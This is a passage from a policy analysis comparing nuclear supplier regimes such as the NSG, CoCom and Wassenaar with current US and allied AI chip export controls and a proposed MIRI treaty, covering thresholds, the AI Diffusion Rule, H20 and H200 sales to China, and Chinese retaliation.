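Iraq's membership of the NPT made buying easier, and a state that had refused to sign would have met more suspicion. But any state that cannot buy a controlled machine can do as Iraq did and buy uncontrolled parts and tools to build the machine itself. For chips, those parts might be lasers, lenses, vacuum pumps or spares for machines the state already owns. The MIRI draft's list would need to include spare parts, and the NSG took 14 years, from 1978 to 1992, to close a similar gap.

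India is the best example of what a large outsider can obtain. The 1992 rule barred it from nearly all nuclear imports because it would not open its military facilities to inspectors. In July 2005 the United States and India announced plans for civil nuclear cooperation, and in September 2008 the NSG agreed to exempt India from that rule. India promised to separate its civil facilities from its military ones, place the civil ones under safeguards and give inspectors wider rights there. It also promised to tighten its export controls and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. In return, NSG members could sell to its civil facilities, and India did not have to sign the NPT or give up any weapons.

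India made concessions to regain access to supplies, so withholding them still gave suppliers some leverage after 34 years. But it had not stopped India from building an arsenal, and imported fuel left India free to use more of its own uranium for weapons. The US desire for closer relations with India was also a major reason for the exemption. A populous country with a large market that stayed outside an AI agreement could probably expect similar terms, and every such exemption gives other states less reason to join.

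India has not managed to join the NSG. China led the opposition to India's entry in 2016 and insisted in 2019 that India sign the NPT first. Pakistan, another nuclear-armed state outside the treaty, applied in May 2016 and has not been admitted either.

China's reactor sales to Pakistan are a harder case for the group. The full-scope rule exempted contracts drawn up by 3 April 1992, and NTI notes that China and Russia went on honouring older contracts with Pakistan and India. China joined the NSG in 2004 and has since built several more reactors in Pakistan, arguing that an agreement made before it joined already covered them. The United States disputed this, but no member could veto another's sale.

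The sales probably did little direct harm, because the reactors are under safeguards and Pakistan already had nuclear weapons. They matter more as a warning for an AI agreement that includes China. China might join, accept the rules and still find reasons to supply a friendly country outside the agreement. If each supplier licensed its own exports, the other members would have no way to prevent this, which is a good argument for the MIRI draft's central authorisation.

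Pakistan also became a supplier. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan stole centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. Pakistan used them to build an enrichment programme with parts bought abroad, and Khan's network later sold designs and equipment to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan belonged to neither the NPT nor the NSG, so it had not promised to control such exports. Similarly, a non-party that could make AI chips, most likely China, could supply other non-parties.

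### How much credit do the controls deserve?

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 new states might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade, but only nine states have them today (Knox and Squassoni 2021). This difference is weak evidence that export controls worked, because a US Defense Department memo from earlier in 1963 had predicted only eight newcomers. The department expected cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions and moral pressure to hold other states back, and none of these depends on a suppliers' group.

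Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) gives suppliers much more of the credit. Gheorghe identified who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants, and compared the history of this trade with the appearance of new nuclear-armed states.

| Period | Relations between the great powers | New nuclear-armed states | Average interval |
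|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Intense US–Soviet rivalry | 7 | About 4 years |
| 1975–90 | Milder US–Soviet rivalry | 2 | 8 years |
| 1991–2014 | United States dominant | 1 | 24 years |

Gheorghe argues that competing suppliers offer buyers lower prices and looser conditions. The great powers can stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, but only if their rivalry is mild enough for them to cooperate. The United States and the Soviet Union formed such a cartel in 1975, and sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants then fell sharply. On this theory, a world with several competing great powers should see more proliferation.

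The timing fits, but there are only ten cases, and other things changed in the same years. Most states joined the NPT, and the United States pressed allies such as South Korea and Taiwan hard to give up their programmes. The NSG was also inactive for most of the middle period, although its guidelines remained in force.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, is far more sceptical about supply controls. The study concerns the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder filled with uranium gas. The heavier isotope, uranium-238, drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Because one machine enriches the gas so little, a plant links many of them and passes the enriched gas from each stage to the next. The basic design, from the 1960s, is inefficient by modern standards, but it can produce material for a bomb in a plant small enough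 to hide.

Kemp traced the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries, examined what the machine requires, and drew on studies that the US and British governments once kept secret. *3 Questions*, an MIT News interview with Kemp, adds that the research covered 21 programmes and included conversations with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, such as Pakistan and Iran.

Thirteen of the twenty countries built enrichment facilities without outside help, according to *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a commentary by Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, reports that 14 countries got centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. The two counts probably use slightly different criteria.

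Kemp concludes that technology was a real barrier but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s, because ordinary countries' industrial skills kept improving while the centrifuge hardly changed. Existing controls would not have stopped most of these programmes, so Kemp wants governments to put more effort into addressing why states seek nuclear weapons. Most of the states that could enrich uranium, including Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb.

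The study covers only countries that developed centrifuges, so it leaves out any that export controls discouraged from starting. Kemp also thinks controls are of some use, because they restrict the spread of better centrifuges and of other routes to a bomb, and make things harder for states that are bad at organising research, such as Libya and possibly Iraq. Jenkins likewise notes that a state without foreign suppliers must spend time solving problems that a supplier would have solved.

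One reply to Kemp is that states able to work alone may still choose to seek help. Introducing a discussion between Matthew Kroenig and David Albright, who had both written books on nuclear trade, Carnegie (2010) observed that states pursuing nuclear weapons rarely build their programmes on their own. This is compatible with Kemp's count, since many of the countries in it never built weapons. If states that want a bomb usually look for help, controls can still affect them, even when they could have managed without it.

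Another reply, which Montgomery makes in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, is that the Khan network slowed proliferation. Urenco had already abandoned the design that Khan stole. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they lacked the designers' practical knowledge of why they had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to pursue the stolen design. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simple centrifuges that countries developed themselves. Iran and Libya then inherited the same problems.

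Those lost years are weak evidence for export controls, because they came from a bad design that Pakistan had managed to get. They fit Kemp's view at least as well, since the countries that worked alone were faster. The network's later history is better evidence. Its customers all used the same parts, so anyone who ordered those parts attracted attention. US and British intelligence had thoroughly penetrated the network by 2003, when they followed centrifuge parts from the factory to the BBC China, a ship bound for Libya, and had the ship intercepted. Exposure of the network partly revealed its customers' programmes, and knowledge of the machines helped the designers of Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges.

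North Korea did better. It chose a superior Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009. It had earlier ordered aluminium tubes whose size suggested their purpose, which gave a warning. Controls are therefore useful partly as a source of intelligence, because a state that has to buy abroad in secret leaves traces. These traces become rarer once the state can make what it needs.

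### Where chips fit the nuclear model, and where they do not

The small number of manufacturers gives chip controls a clear advantage over nuclear ones. Belfield cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each dual-use good on the NSG's list, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three. The comparison is slightly unfair because many dual-use goods are ordinary industrial products, such as machine tools. An EUV machine is more like an enrichment plant, which few states have ever sold, though even enrichment has had several suppliers.

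Gheorghe illustrates why the number matters. A buyer with ten possible suppliers, who invites four of them at a time to compete, can arrange

10! ÷ (4! × 6!) = 210

different contests. With three suppliers and two bidders at a time, there are only three. With one supplier there are none, and Gheorghe notes that this has hardly ever happened in the nuclear market. It is the normal situation for EUV. No competitor can undercut ASML if the Dutch government refuses a licence, so an agreement would not need the NSG's rule about consulting the government that refused first. On the other hand, a decision by that one government to resume sales would end the control completely.

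Chipmaking equipment has changed faster than centrifuges did. Centrifuges spread because their design stayed the same, and attempts to replace it were slow. The United States gave up its laser enrichment programme in 1999 after 27 years and more than $2 billion, according to Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. The effort to develop EUV lithography, by contrast, succeeded, and a state that caught up with today's machines might find that the leading firms had already developed better ones.

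Even the older chipmaking machines have proved harder to copy than centrifuges. Countries began to master the basic centrifuge within 10 or 20 years of its invention. Immersion DUV machines have been around for about 20 years and still have only two established makers, although Chinese toolmakers are trying to build their own.

Advances in chip technology help export controls preserve a lead, but they don't help enforce a fixed limit such as the MIRI draft's 10^24 FLOP, which old chips can still reach. An AI treaty would share this problem with the nuclear treaty, because the technical requirements for a bomb don't change either.

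The NSG could restrict a small part of nuclear trade and allow the rest. A country that wants electricity needs a reactor and fuel, but it can buy the fuel without owning an enrichment plant. Trade in AI chips can't be divided this way, because the same chip can run a hospital's software or help train a prohibited model. The nearest equivalent to selling fuel is selling access to chips or finished models over a network. Belfield makes a similar comparison between a jointly trained model, which members license, and a central enrichment plant, which ships reactor fuel to power stations.

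Restricting sales also costs chip suppliers far more than it cost nuclear suppliers. Gheorghe finds few new sales of nuclear facilities after 1991, so governments gave up little business by agreeing to the NSG's rules. AI chips are among the most valuable exports of the United States and Taiwan, and companies would press constantly for exceptions.

Applied to chips, the NSG's full-scope rule would require a non-party that wanted to buy any AI chips to open all its large data centres to inspectors, including those that used chips it had made itself or acquired earlier. The MIRI draft would instead deny sales to non-parties by default, so they could earn supplies only by joining. Belfield's plan is closer to the NSG's rule. But an inspection condition works only on buyers who want the goods more than they want secrecy. India chose to go without for 16 years, and China would probably do the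 same if it stayed outside an agreement.

The NSG could also rely on an existing inspectorate, the IAEA. The agency was founded in 1957 and did not settle its standard inspection terms until the early 1970s. AI has no comparable agency, so suppliers who wanted to sell under safeguards would first have to create one.

Limits are easier to set for uranium and plutonium than for computing power. The IAEA plans its inspections around roughly the amount of material needed for a first bomb, which it puts at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Physics fixes these quantities within fairly narrow bounds. Chips are easy to count and can be scored by total processing performance (TPP), but nobody knows how much computing produces a dangerous AI system, and the amount falls as methods improve. Unlike plutonium, a finished model can also be copied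 at almost no cost.

Whether inspectors could find a hidden site depends on the limit they are enforcing. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so the 100 chips that could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under four months would draw

100 × 700 watts = 70 kilowatts,

not counting cooling and other equipment. An ordinary commercial building can supply that. A run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips and 70 megawatts, which is very hard to hide. Montgomery reports that heat probably gave away a secret North Korean enrichment plant at Kangson. With a low limit, a secret AI project would be about as hard to find as a small centrifuge plant, which Kemp considers extremely difficult to detect.

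A state outside the agreement would struggle to make its own chips, so supplier control suits chips better than centrifuges at the production stage. But it suits chips less well than centrifuges after they are sold, because a small number of chips can do prohibited work in an ordinary building.

### CoCom and Wassenaar as alternative models

The NSG included both the United States and the Soviet Union, so it is a precedent for an AI agreement that includes China. The closest precedent for an agreement that excludes China is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies ran it from 1949 to 1994 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc and China. Members agreed on common lists, and any member could block another's request to sell a listed item. This veto made CoCom stricter than the NSG, but firms still evaded it. In the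 early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

CoCom depended on its members sharing an enemy and needing American protection, and they dissolved it soon after the Cold War ended. CoCom aimed to weaken the states it targeted rather than persuade them to accept a rule, so the Soviet Union could not regain access to controlled goods by accepting inspections. An AI agreement that copied CoCom might slow China down, but it would give China no reason to limit its own AI.

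The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom in 1996 and covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. It has 42 members, including Russia but not China. Members agree on control lists by consensus, and each then decides on its own exports. This avoids quarrels over particular sales, but a single member can hold up changes to the lists. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members introduced new technology controls through national law instead of waiting for Russia to agree.

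| Arrangement | Main rival a member? | Who can block a particular sale |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom | No | Any member |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Yes | Only the exporting government |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Russia yes, China no | Only the exporting government |
| MIRI draft treaty | Yes | The treaty's central bodies, subject to US and Chinese vetoes |

None of the three existing arrangements has combined rival powers with collective control over individual sales. CoCom's members could accept one another's vetoes because they were allies. The NSG included rivals, but they had to accept only common guidelines, which each applied for itself. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have to share control over individual sales despite being rivals. If Gheorghe is right that supplier cartels work only when rivalry between the great powers is mild, relations between the United States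 and China would probably have to improve a good deal first.

### The charge of unfairness

Critics have long complained that supply controls divide the world into haves and have-nots. The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons until they agree to disarm, and forbids them to everyone else. In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination" and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes the long-standing argument of many developing states that export controls break this promise. China, itself a member of the NSG, put resolutions on the subject to the UN General Assembly in 2021, 2022 and 2024, and each won more support than the last.

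*Limiting the proliferation of WMD means of delivery* (2022) notes that the main missile export regime drew the same criticism as nuclear trade controls, as did a later code of conduct meant to attract more members. It suggests that suppliers should focus less on diplomatic declarations and more on increasing the practical benefits of taking part.

Suppliers answer that controls make peaceful trade possible. A government is more willing to sell a reactor if it trusts the buyer not to misuse it, and with the NSG's common terms, both sides know what to expect. The group points out that few NPT members have ever been refused, and that almost all refusals involved states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. The United States also argues that Article IV gives no unconditional right to technology. Maletta and colleagues count 25 American nuclear cooperation agreements, covering 49 countries.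 The IAEA also helps poorer members use nuclear methods in medicine and farming.

This is a fair answer for a country that wants power stations or cancer treatment. It does not address the objection that five states keep their nuclear weapons, and a government with a dangerous neighbour may care more about that than about trade.

Belfield accepts that a Secure Chips Agreement would invite the same criticism, since some states would have access to a powerful technology and others would not. Any state could qualify by accepting safeguards, but the firms that train the largest models are mostly American or Chinese, so many countries would be agreeing to rules for an industry they do not have. The MIRI draft is more equal in one respect, because its ban on large training runs would also apply to the United States and China. No member would keep superintelligence for itself as the five nuclear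 powers keep their weapons. But the United States and China would still hold the only vetoes, and governments that already resent the NSG would probably object to that.

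## How do today's chip export controls work, and do the supplier states hold together?

Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the most capable AI chips, and the machines for making them, out of China. The controls target China as a rival. They don't enforce any agreement it has signed, and it can't regain access by limiting its own AI, so they resemble CoCom more than the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But they are the only large attempt so far to withhold AI chips, and they rely on the same supplier states that an AI agreement would need.

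### How US officials judge a sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, who will use it and for what, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS.

An American firm that wants to sell AI chips to a company in Shanghai first checks the Commerce Control List, which describes each controlled item in technical terms. The description of AI chips is mostly about performance, and if the firm's chips meet it, the firm needs a licence to sell them to any customer in China. Before 2022, the United States blocked direct sales only to buyers with open links to the Chinese military, and shell companies bought the same chips on the military's behalf. Because the rule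 now covers the whole country, officials don't have to tell honest buyers from front companies.

The exporter must also check who will use the goods. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions, including Huawei and SMIC, and exporters need a licence to send them goods that other Chinese firms can buy freely. These restrictions apply only to those named on the list. In 2020 Huawei sold its phone business Honor to a group backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to buying American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The memory maker CXMT, which leads China's attempt to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), was also still unlisted in September 2025 and could buy American chipmaking machines.

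Controls on use fill some of these gaps. Since 2022 exporters have needed a licence for almost any American item, even an ordinary one, if they know it will help make advanced chips in China. BIS first defined advanced chips as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, and flash memory with at least 128 layers. American citizens and firms also need a licence to support such production themselves, even if every machine in the fab is foreign. To impose this rule on people and firms, BIS had to rule that advanced chips could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. CSIS calls this step novel, and no ally has copied it.

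If the sale needs a licence, officials review the application under either a presumption of denial or a case-by-case policy, which lets them weigh each sale and attach conditions. BIS can move a chip from one policy to the other by publishing a new rule, without a vote in Congress or a period for public comment. This lets BIS respond quickly when a company finds a loophole, but it also lets a president relax the controls as quickly as tighten them.

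### How US law reaches goods made abroad

Most AI chips come from Taiwan and do not have to enter the United States, but the foreign direct product rule extends US export law to them. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if it was produced directly with American technology or software, or if it came from a plant whose equipment is the product of American technology.

TSMC's chips easily meet this test because engineers usually design them with American software, and TSMC etches and inspects them with American machines. If a chip is powerful enough to be on the control list, anyone shipping it from Taiwan to China needs an American licence, whatever the designer's nationality. In 2020, BIS applied the rule to chips made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders.

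A lithography machine made in the Netherlands is a less clear case, because most of its technology is European. For years US law covered such a machine mainly if its share of American parts exceeded a threshold, and some machines fell below it. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American chip. It also counted a chip as American if American machines had made it. CSIS reads this as covering nearly every chip, and therefore nearly every modern chipmaking machine.

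In principle this gives Washington control over ASML's exports, but BIS exempted countries whose controls it considered close enough to its own, including the Netherlands and Japan. A Dutch machine bound for China therefore still needs a Dutch licence rather than an American one. South Korea had no exemption, so sales of Korean HBM to China came under US law even though the Korean government had not restricted them.

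### What companies did about the thresholds

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The rule included the data-transfer threshold because a large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

Nvidia's A100, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes a second, met both thresholds. Nvidia slowed the link to 400 gigabytes a second without reducing the chip's computing performance, and sold this version in China as the A800. It modified the H100 in a similar way to make the H800. BIS later conceded that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which startled investors in January 2025, on H800s that were legal to sell to China until October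 2023.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of link speed and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could join many small chips, each below the limit, into something as good as a large one. Data-centre chips now needed a licence from a TPP of 2,400 in most cases, or from 1,600 if their density was at least 3.2. Nvidia answered with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and an area of about 814 square millimetres:

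2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9.

It fell just under both limits. When a threshold is published, designers can build chips that fall just below it. The MIRI draft treaty would be harder to get around this way, because its rule for non-parties covers all advanced chips and its 16-chip allowance counts memory as well as arithmetic.

In December 2024, BIS introduced rules to limit China's ability to make its own AI chips. It restricted sales of HBM and advanced packaging equipment to all of China, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked organisations to the Entity List. The HBM rule covered stacks sold separately but not those already packaged inside a permitted chip, so HBM could still reach China in Nvidia's H20. The US government closed that route in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence.

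Chinese firms also had advance warning of each tightening. The Congressional Research Service notes that BIS takes a long time to prepare rules and sometimes issues general licences that let sales continue temporarily, which gives Chinese firms time to stockpile. An AI agreement would have the same problem on a larger scale, because governments would negotiate it in public for months or years before any restriction took effect.

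### The AI Diffusion Rule

Until January 2025, US controls on chip exports depended mostly on whether the chips were going to China or another country of concern. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in the last week of the Biden administration, set terms for exports to every country.

| Group | Members | Terms for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier I | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence needed |
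| Tier II | Most other countries | Limited total computing power, with more for approved data centres |
| Tier III | China, Russia, North Korea and others | Presumption of denial |

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The basic allowance for a Tier II country was a TPP of 790 million up to the end of 2027, or

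790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Under the assumptions used earlier for the MIRI draft, a country with 50,000 H100s could finish a 10^24 FLOP training run in under six hours and a 10^27 FLOP run in about eight months. The 50,000-chip allowance was meant to keep the largest AI clusters in the United States and friendly countries, and it would have been far too high to enforce a ban on large training runs.

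This rule came closer than any other American rule to the trade system of an AI agreement, with different terms for insiders and outsiders and limits on what most of the world could buy. But countries could not choose their tier. The rule put Poland, a NATO member, in Tier II, and Poland could not move up by promising anything about its AI. Chip companies and several partner governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions, quotes the official explanation that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

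It then remained formally in place for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts still applied. BIS removed most of it in November 2026, in a rule mainly about Chinese firms' remote access to chips abroad, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. It also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which it regards as likely routes to China. Singling out five countries for a stated reason is easier to defend than ranking the whole world, though those five may disagree.

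### Which AI chips can China lawfully buy?

In August 2025, four months after it restricted the H20, the US government approved its sale to China in return for 15% of the proceeds. In December 2025, President Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. The H200's total processing performance (TPP) is nearly seven times the H20's.

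The Bureau of Industry and Security put this into effect on 15 January 2026. Its rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth (how fast data moves between memory and processor) below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Review policy for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Case by case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Case by case |
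| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

The B200 is part of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H200's. Chips below the October 2023 performance thresholds generally need no licence, but BIS can require one by letter, as it did for the H20.

Under case-by-case review, the exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips and that production for China will not take factory capacity away from them. Total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the exporter has sold for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China and seven other places. Military users remain barred. The one-half limit lets the permitted number of chips rise with American sales. It protects the American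 lead, but an agreement that capped AI itself would have to limit the total.

The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan must first travel to America, where an independent laboratory tests a sample from each batch. The chip incurs a 25% tariff on entry, which is how the government collects its share. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds this arrangement legally doubtful on three grounds. The law behind the tariff is meant for adjusting imports, the export control statute forbids fees in connection with licences, and the US Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. However, it isn't clear who could sue. Chip companies have the most obvious interest, but if they won, the government might stop granting licences.

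The United States has approved the sale of many more AI chips to China than China has received. Licence records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee show approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in six months (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026; CNA, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). Some of the buyers are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military ties. Delivering all the chips would have nearly doubled the 1.12 million AI chips that Epoch AI attributes to Chinese owners. But in July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

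Beijing caused most of the delay. China requires its own import licences for the H200 and granted the first ones to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside mainland China. The American rule still applies a presumption of denial to Chinese firms' facilities in third countries. Together, these restrictions left few obvious places other than Hong Kong to install the chips.

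Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. Its interim chief executive told analysts on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The export rules have not changed, so Nvidia could apply to sell again, but Congress may tighten them further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, including one that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The bills were not yet law in early December, and they would leave the H200 under case-by-case review.

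China turned down most of the H200s it could have bought, probably to protect demand for Huawei's chips and because Washington might cut off supplies again. This is a problem for plans that offer chips as a reward for joining an agreement, because the offer is less attractive to a government that expects the seller to withdraw it later.

### What allied governments can control

The international regimes that most US allies build their export laws around are slow and cannot single out China. CSIS estimates that adding an item to the lists of one such regime, the Wassenaar Arrangement, can take up to three years. The Arrangement's founding document also rules out controls directed against any one state. So when the United States wanted its allies to restrict chipmaking machines, the allies had to use their own national powers.

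| State | What it can do | Where it is weaker than the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Require licences for unlisted goods on public security grounds, under Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation | No list of restricted companies, so it needs sanctions to target one |
| Japan | Require licences for chipmaking equipment under a 1949 trade law | Its list of restricted users covers only weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
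| South Korea | Add goods to its control list, and block transfers of valuable industrial technology | Narrow powers over users, and no rule against supplying advanced Chinese fabs |
| Taiwan | Restrict some exports to China as a whole, and stop its citizens and firms from helping Chinese chipmakers | Narrower powers over users and uses |

None of the four has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. This matters because a company can avoid its home country's controls by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of three chemicals used in chipmaking. A World Bank analysis cited by CSIS found that Japanese firms instead made the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. This was legal, and it meant the control had little effect.

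The Netherlands and Japan agreed in early 2023 to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking machines. Japan put 23 types of equipment under licence in July, and the Dutch rules took effect in September. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the US Senate that Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service advanced fabs in China, and that no ally would restrict named Chinese chip firms or control supplies to Chinese companies building their own chipmaking machines. Japan also declined to adopt a presumption of denial for licence applications. Allied controls have tightened a little since. Taiwan, for instance, added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted users in June 2025.

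Some of these weaknesses come from choice rather than law. The Dutch and Japanese governments already had the powers they used in 2023, but they took most of a year to act after the American rules. China used the delay to buy more chipmaking equipment. Its imports rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, most of it from the Netherlands and Japan. Under an AI agreement, the supplier states would need to draft their new rules before announcing anything and bring them into force on the same day.

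### What pulls the suppliers apart

Firms in the first country to restrict sales lose the most business. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China grew from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion by 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those figures leave out goods that American firms ship from other countries, so they may overstate the loss. But the Chinese market grew in the same years, so American firms had reason to think that foreign competitors were taking their customers.

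Such firms can lobby for weaker controls at home or stricter ones abroad. FDD's *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in Congress in April 2026, that would tighten controls abroad by bringing Dutch and Japanese equipment controls into line with stricter American ones. This would be expensive for the Netherlands, where ASML is one of the largest companies, and the United States is asking for it while Nvidia, an American chip designer, has been selling H200s to China.

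Washington has also used the controls to bargain with China. In May 2025 it required licences for chip-design software going to China, then withdrew the requirement in July after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. In September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have made it harder to evade the list through a renamed subsidiary. Soon after the two governments agreed a trade truce, BIS suspended this rule for a year from 10 November 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that BIS had added no Chinese company to the list since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade (Shepardson and Freifeld, Reuters).

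A defender of these trades could say that American factories needed the magnets, and that a control is useful in a negotiation only if the government is able to lift it. But the Congressional Research Service reports that some former US officials were concerned about trading security decisions for concessions or revenue. They pointed out that Washington had in the past rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate on such terms. The effect on allies may be more serious, because a Dutch minister can more easily ask ASML to give up sales for security than for an American trade deal.

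In an AI agreement, some bargaining would be legitimate, because suppliers would withhold chips in order to trade them for membership. But a supplier that started trading chips for tariff concessions or minerals would do harm. This can happen quickly, as it did with the H20 chip, which the US government permitted, restricted, and then approved for a fee, all within 2025.

### China's power to retaliate

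China is also a supplier state. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, and produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into some specialised chips. It has restricted exports of rare earths, gallium and germanium in response to American controls. Chinese regulators have also delayed or blocked mergers between foreign chip companies. When Nvidia bought the network company Mellanox in 2020, they required Nvidia to keep supplying Chinese customers, and in September 2025 they found it in breach of the merger conditions. A company under such conditions may be unable to obey both the Chinese and American governments.

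Allies are also exposed to Chinese retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China would not "just swallow" Dutch restrictions. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, China stopped exports from the company's Chinese plant. European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. In November, the Dutch government suspended the order that had given it control.

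Also in October 2025, China announced its own version of the foreign direct product rule. It would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made anywhere in the world if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China suspended it as part of the truce with Washington. CSIS had already observed that China was copying the American legal powers that US allies lack.

Retaliation of this kind has limits, since China loses sales and buyers can open mines and refineries elsewhere. But replacing Chinese refining would take years, and a shortage of magnets stops car factories within weeks. A coalition that withheld chips from China would first need stockpiles or other sources of these materials. If China belonged to the agreement, the coalition would have China's supply, and few states outside it could retaliate by withholding anything comparable.

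### Can American law stand in for allied consent?

The United States may be able to enforce its controls without allied governments acting, because it can put pressure on companies directly. No advanced fab works without American machines and software, so a firm that ignored the foreign direct product rule would risk losing the ability to make chips for any customer. In November 2024 the United States ordered TSMC to stop making certain AI chips for Chinese customers, without waiting for Taiwan to pass a law. The HBM rule also covered Korean memory makers without a decision by Seoul.

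The United States can use the reach of its laws to get allies to agree to export controls, as well as to restrict their firms without their agreement. BIS exempts countries with similar controls, so a government that adopts its own keeps the power to license its own firms. Most governments would prefer that to having Washington license them. On this view, the differences between allies' laws matter little, because each ally can meet the American minimum in its own way.

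But the United States has held back from using this power where it would matter most. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which avoided testing whether either government would tell its firms to disregard an American order. The rule also covers people less well than goods, since it does not stop Dutch engineers from repairing a machine in Shanghai if they carry no controlled parts or information. Enforcing the rule abroad requires records and inspections that only the host government can compel, and an angry ally can be slow to help.

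Companies can also adapt. Each extension of US law gives foreign toolmakers a reason to remove American parts, though this is difficult today, and gives Chinese fabs a reason to prefer suppliers that have done so. An American official told Reuters in 2022 that unilateral controls would lose effectiveness over time if other countries did not join, and nothing since suggests otherwise.

Other governments may not accept American law applying on their soil. When BIS issued its November 2026 rule, China's foreign ministry called it "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Friendly governments also dislike such rules, although they say so more quietly.

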